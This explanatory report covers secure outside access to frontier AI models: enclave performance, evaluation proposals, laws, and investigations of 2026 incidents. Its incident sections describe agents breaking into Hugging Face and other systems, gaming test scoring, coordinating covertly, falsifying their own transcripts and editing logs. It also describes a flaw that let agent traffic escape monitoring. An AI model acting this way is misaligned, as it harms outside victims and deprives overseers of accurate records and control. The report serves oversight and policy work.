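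The model was GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion weights that anyone can download. It ran on eight H200 GPUs, which belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, so the traffic between them was not encrypted. At one byte per weight, the model takes up about 744 of the GPUs' roughly 1,130 gigabytes of combined memory. At two bytes per weight, neither it nor the imaginary trillion-weight model would fit.

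The tool, vllm-lens, comes from the UK AI Security Institute. It works with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and attaches small pieces of code called hooks to the model's layers, which copy out each layer's activations as it finishes. The tool can also steer a model, but McCann-Sayles and Verma report no steering results. Pour Demain also demonstrated controls on who could request data and what could leave the enclave.

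Confidential computing slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7 per cent in ordinary use and by 33.4 per cent with vllm-lens attached. The slowdown is larger with vllm-lens because the CPU has to send the GPU a separate command for each operation, and a single token takes hundreds of operations. Normally, vLLM saves time by recording the whole sequence once and then replaying it with one command per token. The hooks in vllm-lens are Python code that runs on the CPU, and a replay on the GPU skips them, so vllm-lens has to turn the recording off.

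Each of those commands has to cross the encrypted link between CPU and GPU. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that confidential mode raised the time to issue one command from 7.4 to 26 microseconds on a newer B300 GPU. On Hopper, the time only about doubled. On the B300, issuing 500 commands per token would add 9.3 milliseconds to every token, while a single replay command would add almost nothing.

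McCann-Sayles and Verma tested this explanation by switching off the recording without attaching the tool. The times below appear to come from a model other than GLM-5.1.

| Set-up | Without confidential computing | With it | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, vllm-lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

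Nearly all of the extra slowdown appeared before anyone attached the tool, so copying the activations adds little time. The table also shows a larger slowdown that the percentages don't include. Switching off the recording made the model about three and a half times slower even without an enclave. Running the tool in an enclave took almost five times as long as ordinary, unprotected use.

A better-designed tool could recover much of the lost speed. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggested switching off the recording only for the layers under study, but nobody had yet done so. A probe often needs only one layer, so the rest of the model could run at nearly full speed.

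### What confidential computing costs

Measurements on newer hardware vary widely. Trask and colleagues give an overhead of less than 5 per cent for the double-blind trial, but the figure comes from a 2023 article by Nvidia. On B300 GPUs, Verma and Drean found that text generation slowed by about 1 per cent with software adapted to confidential mode. With ordinary vLLM, it slowed by about 30 per cent when the GPUs were busy and by more than 100 per cent when they handled few requests at once. Phala, another seller of enclave computing, reports a performance loss on the B300 of 13 to 22 per cent for ordinary models and up to 25 per cent for mixture-of-experts models.

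A GPU handling many requests at once spreads the fixed overhead of each crossing over many answers. This helps an auditor who runs a thousand test questions together, but not a researcher who tries one prompt, looks at the activations and then tries another. The hooks add to the researcher's overhead.

Faster GPUs do not reduce the slowdown either. In Phala's tests, the same software lost about 10 per cent of its speed on an RTX Pro 6000 workstation card and about 26 per cent on the much faster B300. The B300 does the arithmetic in less time, but its encrypted link is hardly any quicker, so data transfer takes up a larger share of the total time. Loading a model into an enclave is slow too. A 120-billion-weight model took 287 seconds to load with the standard software, though the hardware could have moved the same data in under a minute. An audit that starts a fresh enclave for every test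 would repeat this delay.

Bulk copying of activations is less of a problem. A 70-billion-weight model produces about 1.3 megabytes of activations per token if the tool records every layer, so two million tokens produce about 2.6 terabytes. At the speeds Verma and Drean measured for copying from the CPU to a B300, this would take 47 seconds by the fastest method without confidential mode and just under three minutes by the best method with it. If copying from the GPU to the CPU is similarly fast, both times are small compared with the time the model needs to process the text.

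Verma and Drean also measured how much confidential mode slows fine-tuning. On eight H200s, adjusting all the weights of Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, lost 18 per cent of its speed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights, lost 32 per cent. On eight B300s, the losses for Llama 3.3 were 21 and 30 per cent. LoRA loses more because it does less arithmetic per step while the CPU sends almost as many commands. Each figure comes from a single run, and none of the runs was an audit. But the audit method that exposed hidden abilities in the UK institute's game trained a model on one worked answer at a time, and a slowdown of a third hardly matters in such a short run.

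Even if a fivefold slowdown made a one-hour experiment take five hours, waiting for approval could easily take longer. At the 2024 trial's rate of 27 minutes per approval, a researcher who wanted to run 20 versions of an experiment would spend nine hours getting them approved, with staff from both organisations on the call throughout.

### The glass-box proposal

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a way to give outside evaluators access to a model's internals without a new agreement for every program. The model runs in an enclave, and the evaluator sends requests through a standard instrument interface, which provides signals from inside the model but not the raw weights. The paper calls this "de facto glass-box" access, much like the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe.

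An evaluator might request the activations of one layer on a given prompt, or the model's answer after a specified change to those activations. Each developer would connect the interface to its private code once, and evaluators could then use the same requests on models from different companies. Evaluators could also ask for "the layer halfway through" without knowing how a model's code names and arranges its layers, which they had to know to write hooks in the earlier trials.

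Everything the interface returns then passes through a controlled exit, which limits how much anyone could learn about the weights. Pour Demain's design has a similar exit and would also offer gradients with respect to the input. If the developer's employees inspect the outgoing data, they see what the auditor is looking for and has found. Fixed rules in the enclave would avoid that, but they wouldn't cover unusual requests. The proposal describes three ways to set up a facility, each dividing trust differently among the parties, in the hope that more developers will take part.

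The proposal calls the underlying confidential computing ready for production. That is a fair description of products that companies already sell and use, but not of their resistance to people who can open the server. The instrument interface is still only a design, and the proposal recommends a limited pilot facility to test it. A standard list of requests also gives up some of the flexibility that Casper and colleagues considered hard to combine with security.

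### Which techniques have run in an enclave

None of the first five techniques in the table requires a person to read the weights, but the published evidence for most of them is limited.

| Technique | Must a person see the raw weights? | Published use in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | No | Yes: vllm-lens on GLM-5.1 |
| Steering | No | No results; vllm-lens can do it |
| Gradients | No | Only as part of training, in Verma and Drean's speed tests |
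| Fine-tuning | No | Yes, but as speed tests on Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3, not in an audit |
| Comparing weights | No, if a program makes the comparison | Only exact matching by hash, as in *Attestable Audits* |
| Open-ended exploration | Sometimes, though experts dispute this | None |

Fine-tuning computes gradients at every step, so they are closer to practical use than the lack of audits suggests. No one has solved how to decide which gradients may leave the enclave.

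A hash can show only whether two weight files are identical, so comparing hashes would not have identified the padded copy in the UK institute's game. A program that measures how similar two files are could run in an enclave on today's hardware, but no one has published a trial of one.

Open-ended exploration is the work least suited to an enclave, because each new idea needs another approval or has to fit the standard requests. One possible answer is to let an AI agent experiment freely inside the enclave and release only a short report. The agents in *AuditBench* already work without a person choosing each step. But someone would have to check that the report contained no hidden data, and the agent might miss something a person would notice.

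### Private models and inside access

By early December 2026, no published trial had let evaluators examine the internals of a private model. The test of Gemini used a private model but gave evaluators only its answers, and Pour Demain's test of activations used a model whose weights were already public. Tinfoil's other work with partners, which Verma and Drean list, involved Llama and Kimi K2-Thinking, whose weights are also public.

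*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) describes a broader version of the same shortage, reporting that most outside evaluations had not included access to developers' live internal systems. Some evaluators can work with the weights of private models, including for probing and steering, but Trask and colleagues write that they tend to have close ties to the developer, for example as employees. These evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill and increase the number of people who can reach the weights.

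Model size does not explain why AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did not record activations. That model fits on one GPU, and Pour Demain recorded activations from a model that needs eight. To do the same with Gemini, someone would have to write hooks for Google's private software, which AVERI could not fully inspect even to test ordinary answers. Google would also have to decide which activations to release.

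## Incident investigations and the access they needed

Auditors can choose their questions and tools in advance, but incident investigators have to work with whatever records survive, often in a hurry. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Outside researchers investigated the OpenAI case, while Anthropic's staff investigated the Anthropic one, and the two groups had very different access to the models.

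### The evidence an investigator needs

The basic record of an incident is the transcript, which contains everything the model read, wrote and did, including its written reasoning. System logs add what happened on the machines it reached. Both are text that a developer can store away from the weights, so locking the weights hardly affects access to them. If the transcripts are stored inside the weight enclave, a cap on outgoing data could delay an investigation. For example, 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each, at four bytes per token, total 26 gigabytes, which would take about 30 days to leave the enclave at 10 kilobytes per second.

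Investigators also want to rerun the model from some point in the transcript, perhaps with one line changed, to see whether it does the same thing again. They need the exact version involved, since a later one may behave differently. They also need many reruns, because chance affects which tokens a model picks.

Activations are too large to store routinely. At 1.3 megabytes per token, a five-million-token transcript would produce 6.5 terabytes of them. Investigators therefore have to recompute them by feeding the transcript back through the same model, which they can't do if the developer has deleted it.

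| Evidence | Effect of locking the weights | What the developer has to arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Little, unless a cap delays them | Storage outside the weight enclave, or a place to read them inside |
| System logs | None outside the enclave; a hindrance inside | Logs that leave the machine as the program runs |
| Exact version of the model | A help, if the system records hashes and key use | Keeping the encrypted file |
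| Reruns | A hindrance | An approved program that restarts the model from a chosen point |
| Activations | A hindrance | An approved program that records them |

An enclave can also destroy evidence. When an ordinary program fails, the computer may save a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory that engineers use to find the fault. If the program is running a locked model, the dump could contain the weights, so a strict design leaves out crash dumps, along with remote login and most logging. The trials with GPT-2 and Gemini both ended with the enclave shutting down, which wipes its memory, so anything an investigator might want later has to leave the enclave before it shuts down.

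Attestation records make up for some of this. They can show which program a machine loaded and, in a design like *Attestable Audits*, which weights, but they don't show what the model did afterward.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

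The researchers agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The researchers interviewed nine OpenAI staff and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

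They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mostly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The test probably contributed, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of its targets were impossible to exploit in the required way. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The researchers found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

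How much the researchers understood depended heavily on which transcripts they had. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this set, the researchers took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that wrote them, but found only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time the researchers traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent.

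The fuller set changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts by making one command appear while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts contained such falsifications, always in what looked like small tests. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out having missed subtler cases. Many agents also edited the log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the evidence because OpenAI recorded the transcripts through a separate mechanism.

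Other evidence was less secure. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The researchers think the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages, but they had no transcripts from those last days to check. Resets of the agents' containers, the isolated environments where their commands ran, had also erased an estimated 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board.

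An enclave would not have prevented the falsified commands. Attestation normally measures software as it loads, but the agents interfered with a program that was already running. It is more useful to record each action somewhere the model cannot reach, and to copy everything else as soon as someone notices a problem.

The transcripts averaged five million tokens each, and one person would need about 37 years to read them all without a break. The researchers therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5 per cent of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't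 confident that they would have caught any.

### Limits from the contract and limits from security

The other 95 per cent of the attackers came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators could not query it, which ruled out reruns, follow-up questions and examining its activations. OpenAI told them that after the incident the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", so its own researchers could not use it either. This is the only limit in the report that clearly resembles locked weights.

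Encryption did not rule out those methods, though, because OpenAI could presumably have decrypted the model inside an isolated system and let an approved program run it. Keeping the model encrypted was a decision about risk, and a reasonable one for a model that had just helped attack another company, but decrypting it this way would have allowed more investigation without giving anyone the weights.

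Most of the other limits came from the agreement. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier misuse of message boards during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them. They could not search the company's infrastructure for data themselves, but OpenAI gave them several more datasets when they asked.

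OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public report, which paraphrases the rest. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

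### Anthropic's study of its own models

Anthropic's staff had far more access when they studied break-ins by their own models. Their September 2026 assessment covers four incidents, three of them in depth. In each one, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

| | OpenAI incident | Anthropic incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Three outside researchers | Anthropic's staff |
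| Transcripts | About 1,300 | About 481 million searched; a few studied closely |
| Reruns of the main models | No | Yes |
| Activations of the main models | No | Yes |
| Causes in training | Outside the agreement | Examined, without finding a single root cause |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could redact | Anthropic wrote the report |

The reruns overturned Anthropic's first explanation. In July, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

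The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to this plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45 per cent. If the model had acted because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, the second share should have fallen too. The model reliably abandoned its original route only after the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet.

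Another model had stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Someone who read only the original transcript might have wrongly concluded that its training had worked.

Examining the model's activations added less evidence. Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, on 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. In 44 of them, the description suggested that the surroundings were real. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually come before a particular word, found slightly more signs of doubt than in a comparison sample. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive, partly because the autoencoders can invent details. Its researchers put more trust in the model's written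 reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, which they have the most experience interpreting.

Anthropic's staff could also examine the training data, which METR could not do under its agreement with OpenAI. They searched as far back as the Claude 4 models for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. In a separate test, more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning, which may explain why newer models do better. Even with the weights, transcripts and training records, they learned much more about what would make the models stop than about what caused the behaviour.

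Anthropic had the records, but its July search missed a set of transcripts, including one from an incident in January. Staff found them in August while gathering material to share with METR for an outside inquiry that had not yet begun. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases as serious.

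### The victim's side

A victim has its own logs but usually not the attacker's transcripts. Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' records. OpenAI could have shared them without weakening the protection of any weights, though it might have had to reveal some trade secrets.

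Hugging Face also had trouble reading its own logs. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team first submitted them to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, and ran it on the company's own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and any passwords in it, inside the company.

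METR's team ran into the same kind of safeguard, and OpenAI switched it off for them. Both groups were doing legitimate work, but OpenAI knew who METR's researchers were and had a contract with them. A company that keeps its weights private decides who may use the model and for what, so a victim may have to ask its permission during an emergency.

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the providers refused because they could not check who was asking. It proposes that providers make a narrow exception for a victim that sends proof that the logs came from its own systems and that an authorised security team was analysing them. OpenMined is promoting its own technology and describes no trial of it in an incident. An intruder who controlled the victim's systems might be able to produce the same proof.

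### Emergency access to a locked model

Security teams use the term "break-glass access" for a fast way around normal approvals that leaves an obvious trace, like breaking the glass on a fire alarm. A developer that locks its weights would need something like it so that investigators could run a model such as the one OpenAI encrypted. In its statement to METR, OpenAI did not say who could have restored access to that model, or on what grounds.

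Some of the parts already exist. Anthropic's rules for access to weights require a reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expires. An HSM can require three of five officers to approve a change. Under the earlier assumption about the officers' honesty, accepting only two approvals in an emergency would raise the chance that dishonest officers could approve a change on their own from about 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 260. A thief could also stage an emergency to take advantage of the lower requirement. Having officers on call around the clock would be safer than requiring fewer approvals.

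The officers could approve a program instead of releasing the file. Reviewers might prepare this program before any incident. It would run on an isolated network and could restart the model from any point in a transcript, change the text and record activations. The key service would log who approved its use, the program's hash and the time. A copy of that log should go to someone outside the company, because the investigation may cover the company's conduct.

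For the same reason, the officers may not want to unlock a model whose behaviour could embarrass their employer. An outside body holding one of the five cards could witness the decision but not force or block it, while one holding three could unlock the model alone. An investigator's right of access therefore has to come from an agreement or a law, because the key scheme can't provide it safely.

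*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends settling the terms of an investigation before an incident occurs. Evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to that of its senior safety researchers, and a serious incident would prompt a targeted investigation. The developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government. The proposals cover access and escalation but not the keys to the weights, so a company would still need its own procedure for those.

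Agreeing on terms in advance could save a lot of time. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on 29 July, and the investigators received the nearly complete set of transcripts on 15 August, 33 days after the attack ended.

### Inquiries by invitation

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Hundreds of agents could attack another company without meeting this threshold because they were taking a test and the harm was to computer systems. OpenAI could therefore decide whether to invite investigators and what to let them ask.

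METR's dependence on such invitations may affect what it writes. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI beyond the computing credit, and they stand by their conclusions. But they acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

The terms also vary from one engagement to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. It made many redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not an incident inquiry, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative so that other developers would not see it.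 METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

The incident reports are most credible about what they found. The messages between OpenAI's agents show that they coordinated, and Anthropic had no obvious motive to invent the finding that its model kept going when it saw signs of a real target. Claims that something did not happen, such as a more sophisticated attempt to deceive humans, are less credible because the records were incomplete and AI systems read most of the text. The cases also can't show how common such incidents are, because the public knows only about those that somebody detected and disclosed.

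As in the auditing experiments, neither report describes a finding that required a person to read the weights as numbers. Anthropic's reruns suggest that being able to run the exact model helps an investigator more than having a copy of it, though if the model were locked, code review would slow each new experiment.

Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents. The investigation is to last at least eight weeks. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. As of early December 2026, METR did not appear to have published its findings.

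## What laws, audit frameworks and company policies require

METR could look into OpenAI's incident, and can now look into Anthropic's, because each company agreed. Several laws and proposals would give outsiders a firmer claim to access. Many of these documents also require developers to protect their weights, but they vary in how fully they explain how a company can do that while giving outsiders access.

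### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed rules on both subjects. It describes one way for developers of the most capable models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

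Each signatory writes a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers. It covers foreign intelligence services only if the company counts them among its "other expected threat actors".

An appendix lists measures for weights that the company has not published. The company should keep a register of every copy, decrypt the weights only into temporary memory, and use "confidential computing as appropriate, using hardware-based, and attested trusted execution environments". It should also limit how fast data can leave through interfaces to the weights, and how many people can use interfaces without such protections. These are looser versions of measures in the SL5 draft, and a company may replace any of them with something that achieves the same objective. They restrict insiders, but a company can comply while some of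 its staff still work directly with the weights.

Under the Code, outside evaluators should get "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", as well as the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities.) The Code also mentions fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's abilities. The list doesn't include the weights themselves, although it ends with an open-ended reference to other technical details. A developer could therefore provide everything the Code names through programs that run on locked weights.

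The Code addresses the conflict between access and security only in general terms. When a company grants deeper access, it must consider the risks to the model's security and take suitable precautions. Evaluators must have their own security procedures and agree to keep commercial secrets. Their right of access does not exempt them from the background checks for people who might reach the weights. In return, the company may not store or analyse their test questions and answers without permission. In Google's double-blind trial, hardware was meant to enforce the same rule. The Code doesn't settle what happens if a company and an evaluator disagree about what is appropriate.

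A company can do without outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The security commitment does not apply at all to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

### The Commission's right to see the weights

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model directly or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's *Article 92*, an official guide to that part of the Act, states that companies must grant the access requested or face fines. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

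The regulation goes much further than the Code. It lets the Commission request source code, "access to model weights", access to the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and its requests can go beyond that, so a company could not refuse simply because its own staff had no access to the weights.

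The rule that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" would give such a company a better argument. In the auditing experiments, the auditors got everything they needed from programs that ran on the weights, and nobody had to read the weights themselves. But the company must also make sure that no technical constraint seriously hinders the evaluation. If its reviewers took a day to approve each of the Commission's programs, the Commission might reasonably object.

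The provision on logs is the hardest to fit into a secure facility. The Commission may require a company "to disable any logging measures that could track or record" its access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This is reasonable, because a log would show the company what the evaluators were looking for. But access logs are such a basic defence that RAND includes them at SL1, and disabling them would also help an intruder using an evaluator's stolen password. An encrypted log that the company could open only after a suspected theft might satisfy both sides, though the regulation neither requires nor forbids one.

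The appointed experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain "appropriate security protocols", but the regulation doesn't specify a level of security. If the Commission asked for a copy of the weights, that copy would be only as safe as the expert's systems. The Commission can avoid this by specifying in its request that the work take place on the developer's machines.

### Illinois

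The furthest-reaching audit requirement in the United States so far is in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From 2028, it requires annual outside audits of frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July and that comparable laws in California and New York do not require annual outside audits.

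Each of these companies must publish a framework describing, among other things, its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. The Act sets no minimum standard for those practices. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, including the requirement to follow its own framework, so a company that promises little could pass easily.

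The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job. To protect its secrets, the company may insist on "restrictions on note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" and may require the auditor to work on its premises. These terms combine access with security more clearly than anything in the EU Code, because the auditor can examine sensitive material without it leaving the building.

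However, it is better suited to reviewing documents than to testing models. The Act does not mention activations, gradients or running experiments, so an auditor who wanted to test a model would have to argue that the test was necessary to judge compliance. Many audits will probably consist of record reviews and interviews, which auditors can do even if the weights are locked.

The Act requires companies to tell the state about unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or leads to another kind of incident on the Act's list. If a thief copied a frontier model and none of these followed, the company would not have to report the theft.

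### The White House Accord and Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

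By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits would go ahead.

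### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The EU Code's word "appropriate" is very open to interpretation, and Charnock and colleagues tried to make it more precise. The Code's definition refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, and Charnock and colleagues match each of these to one of their three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
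|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

The match is their interpretation, and the Commission has not adopted it in the Code. The Code's introduction states that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. If they are right, that would usually mean grey-box access, including activations, for a new frontier model. Outside evaluators often get less access than that.

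Brundage and colleagues use a similar-sounding scale, AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Even an auditor with access to every activation could not give much assurance without a way to verify which model produced them.

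Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company protects its weights, as well as the models themselves. The auditors' list of weaknesses would also have to be kept secret, because it would be valuable to a thief. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the company can't share directly.

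*Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, sets out a matrix of types of access and their risks. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers, but not regulators, and calls for evaluators to work more closely with cybersecurity researchers. After an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of frontier developers and government institutes, listed secure evaluation infrastructure among the priorities for AI safety research. Their view that it needs research is consistent with the evidence from the enclave trials.

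### Assessors on the developer's premises

An embedded assessor works inside the company with access much like an employee's, while a remote one usually tests the model over the internet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that embedding is more secure when assessors need deep access. A thief can steal a remote assessor's login credentials from the assessor's own network, and leaked keys can stay valid for months. On site, the company can provide the computers, escort the assessors and restrict them to a secure room. Courts use a similar arrangement in patent disputes, where experts read a company's source code on a locked-down computer and take no copies away.

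Auditing on site protects a company's weights better but puts its know-how at somewhat greater risk. An assessor may overhear a conversation, notice a system outside the scope of the review, or learn more from a chat over lunch than from any document.

The effect on independence is also mixed. Embedded assessors can compare what the company tells them with what they see. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that traffic was much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it.

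But embedded assessors also work on the company's computers, under its supervision, and the company may check whatever they take out. It can therefore follow their line of inquiry as they work, which the EU rules try to prevent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving evaluators control over their reports, with a narrow right for the company to remove sensitive details. It also mentions exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. Those might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most tempted to use them when the findings were bad.

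Embedding assessors costs more at the start because the company has to vet them, provide workspaces and assign staff to help them. Few organisations have enough qualified people to send. The paper recommends a continuous presence, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, which is far more than one person for three weeks. Remote work can also become expensive if the company has to build a copy of its internal systems for the evaluator and keep it up to date. Remote access is likely to be cheaper for a fixed set of test questions.

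If the weights are locked, an embedded assessor would submit programs to the same reviewers that the company's own researchers use, so those reviewers would have more to read.

### What companies promise and what they have granted

The leading AI companies promise outside evaluation in their safety frameworks, but with broad qualifications. As quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with third parties "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes external evaluations "as appropriate". These passages don't specify what an evaluator will receive, so a company could meet them with a few days of black-box testing.

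The European Commission's Code requires each signatory's framework to describe the security measures it would need for weights at each tier of risk, but the description can be high-level. Anthropic's ASL-3 controls, one example of such measures, are not intended to stop sophisticated insiders.

Some chief executives have since gone further than the frameworks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced that his company was "unilaterally committing" to having embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

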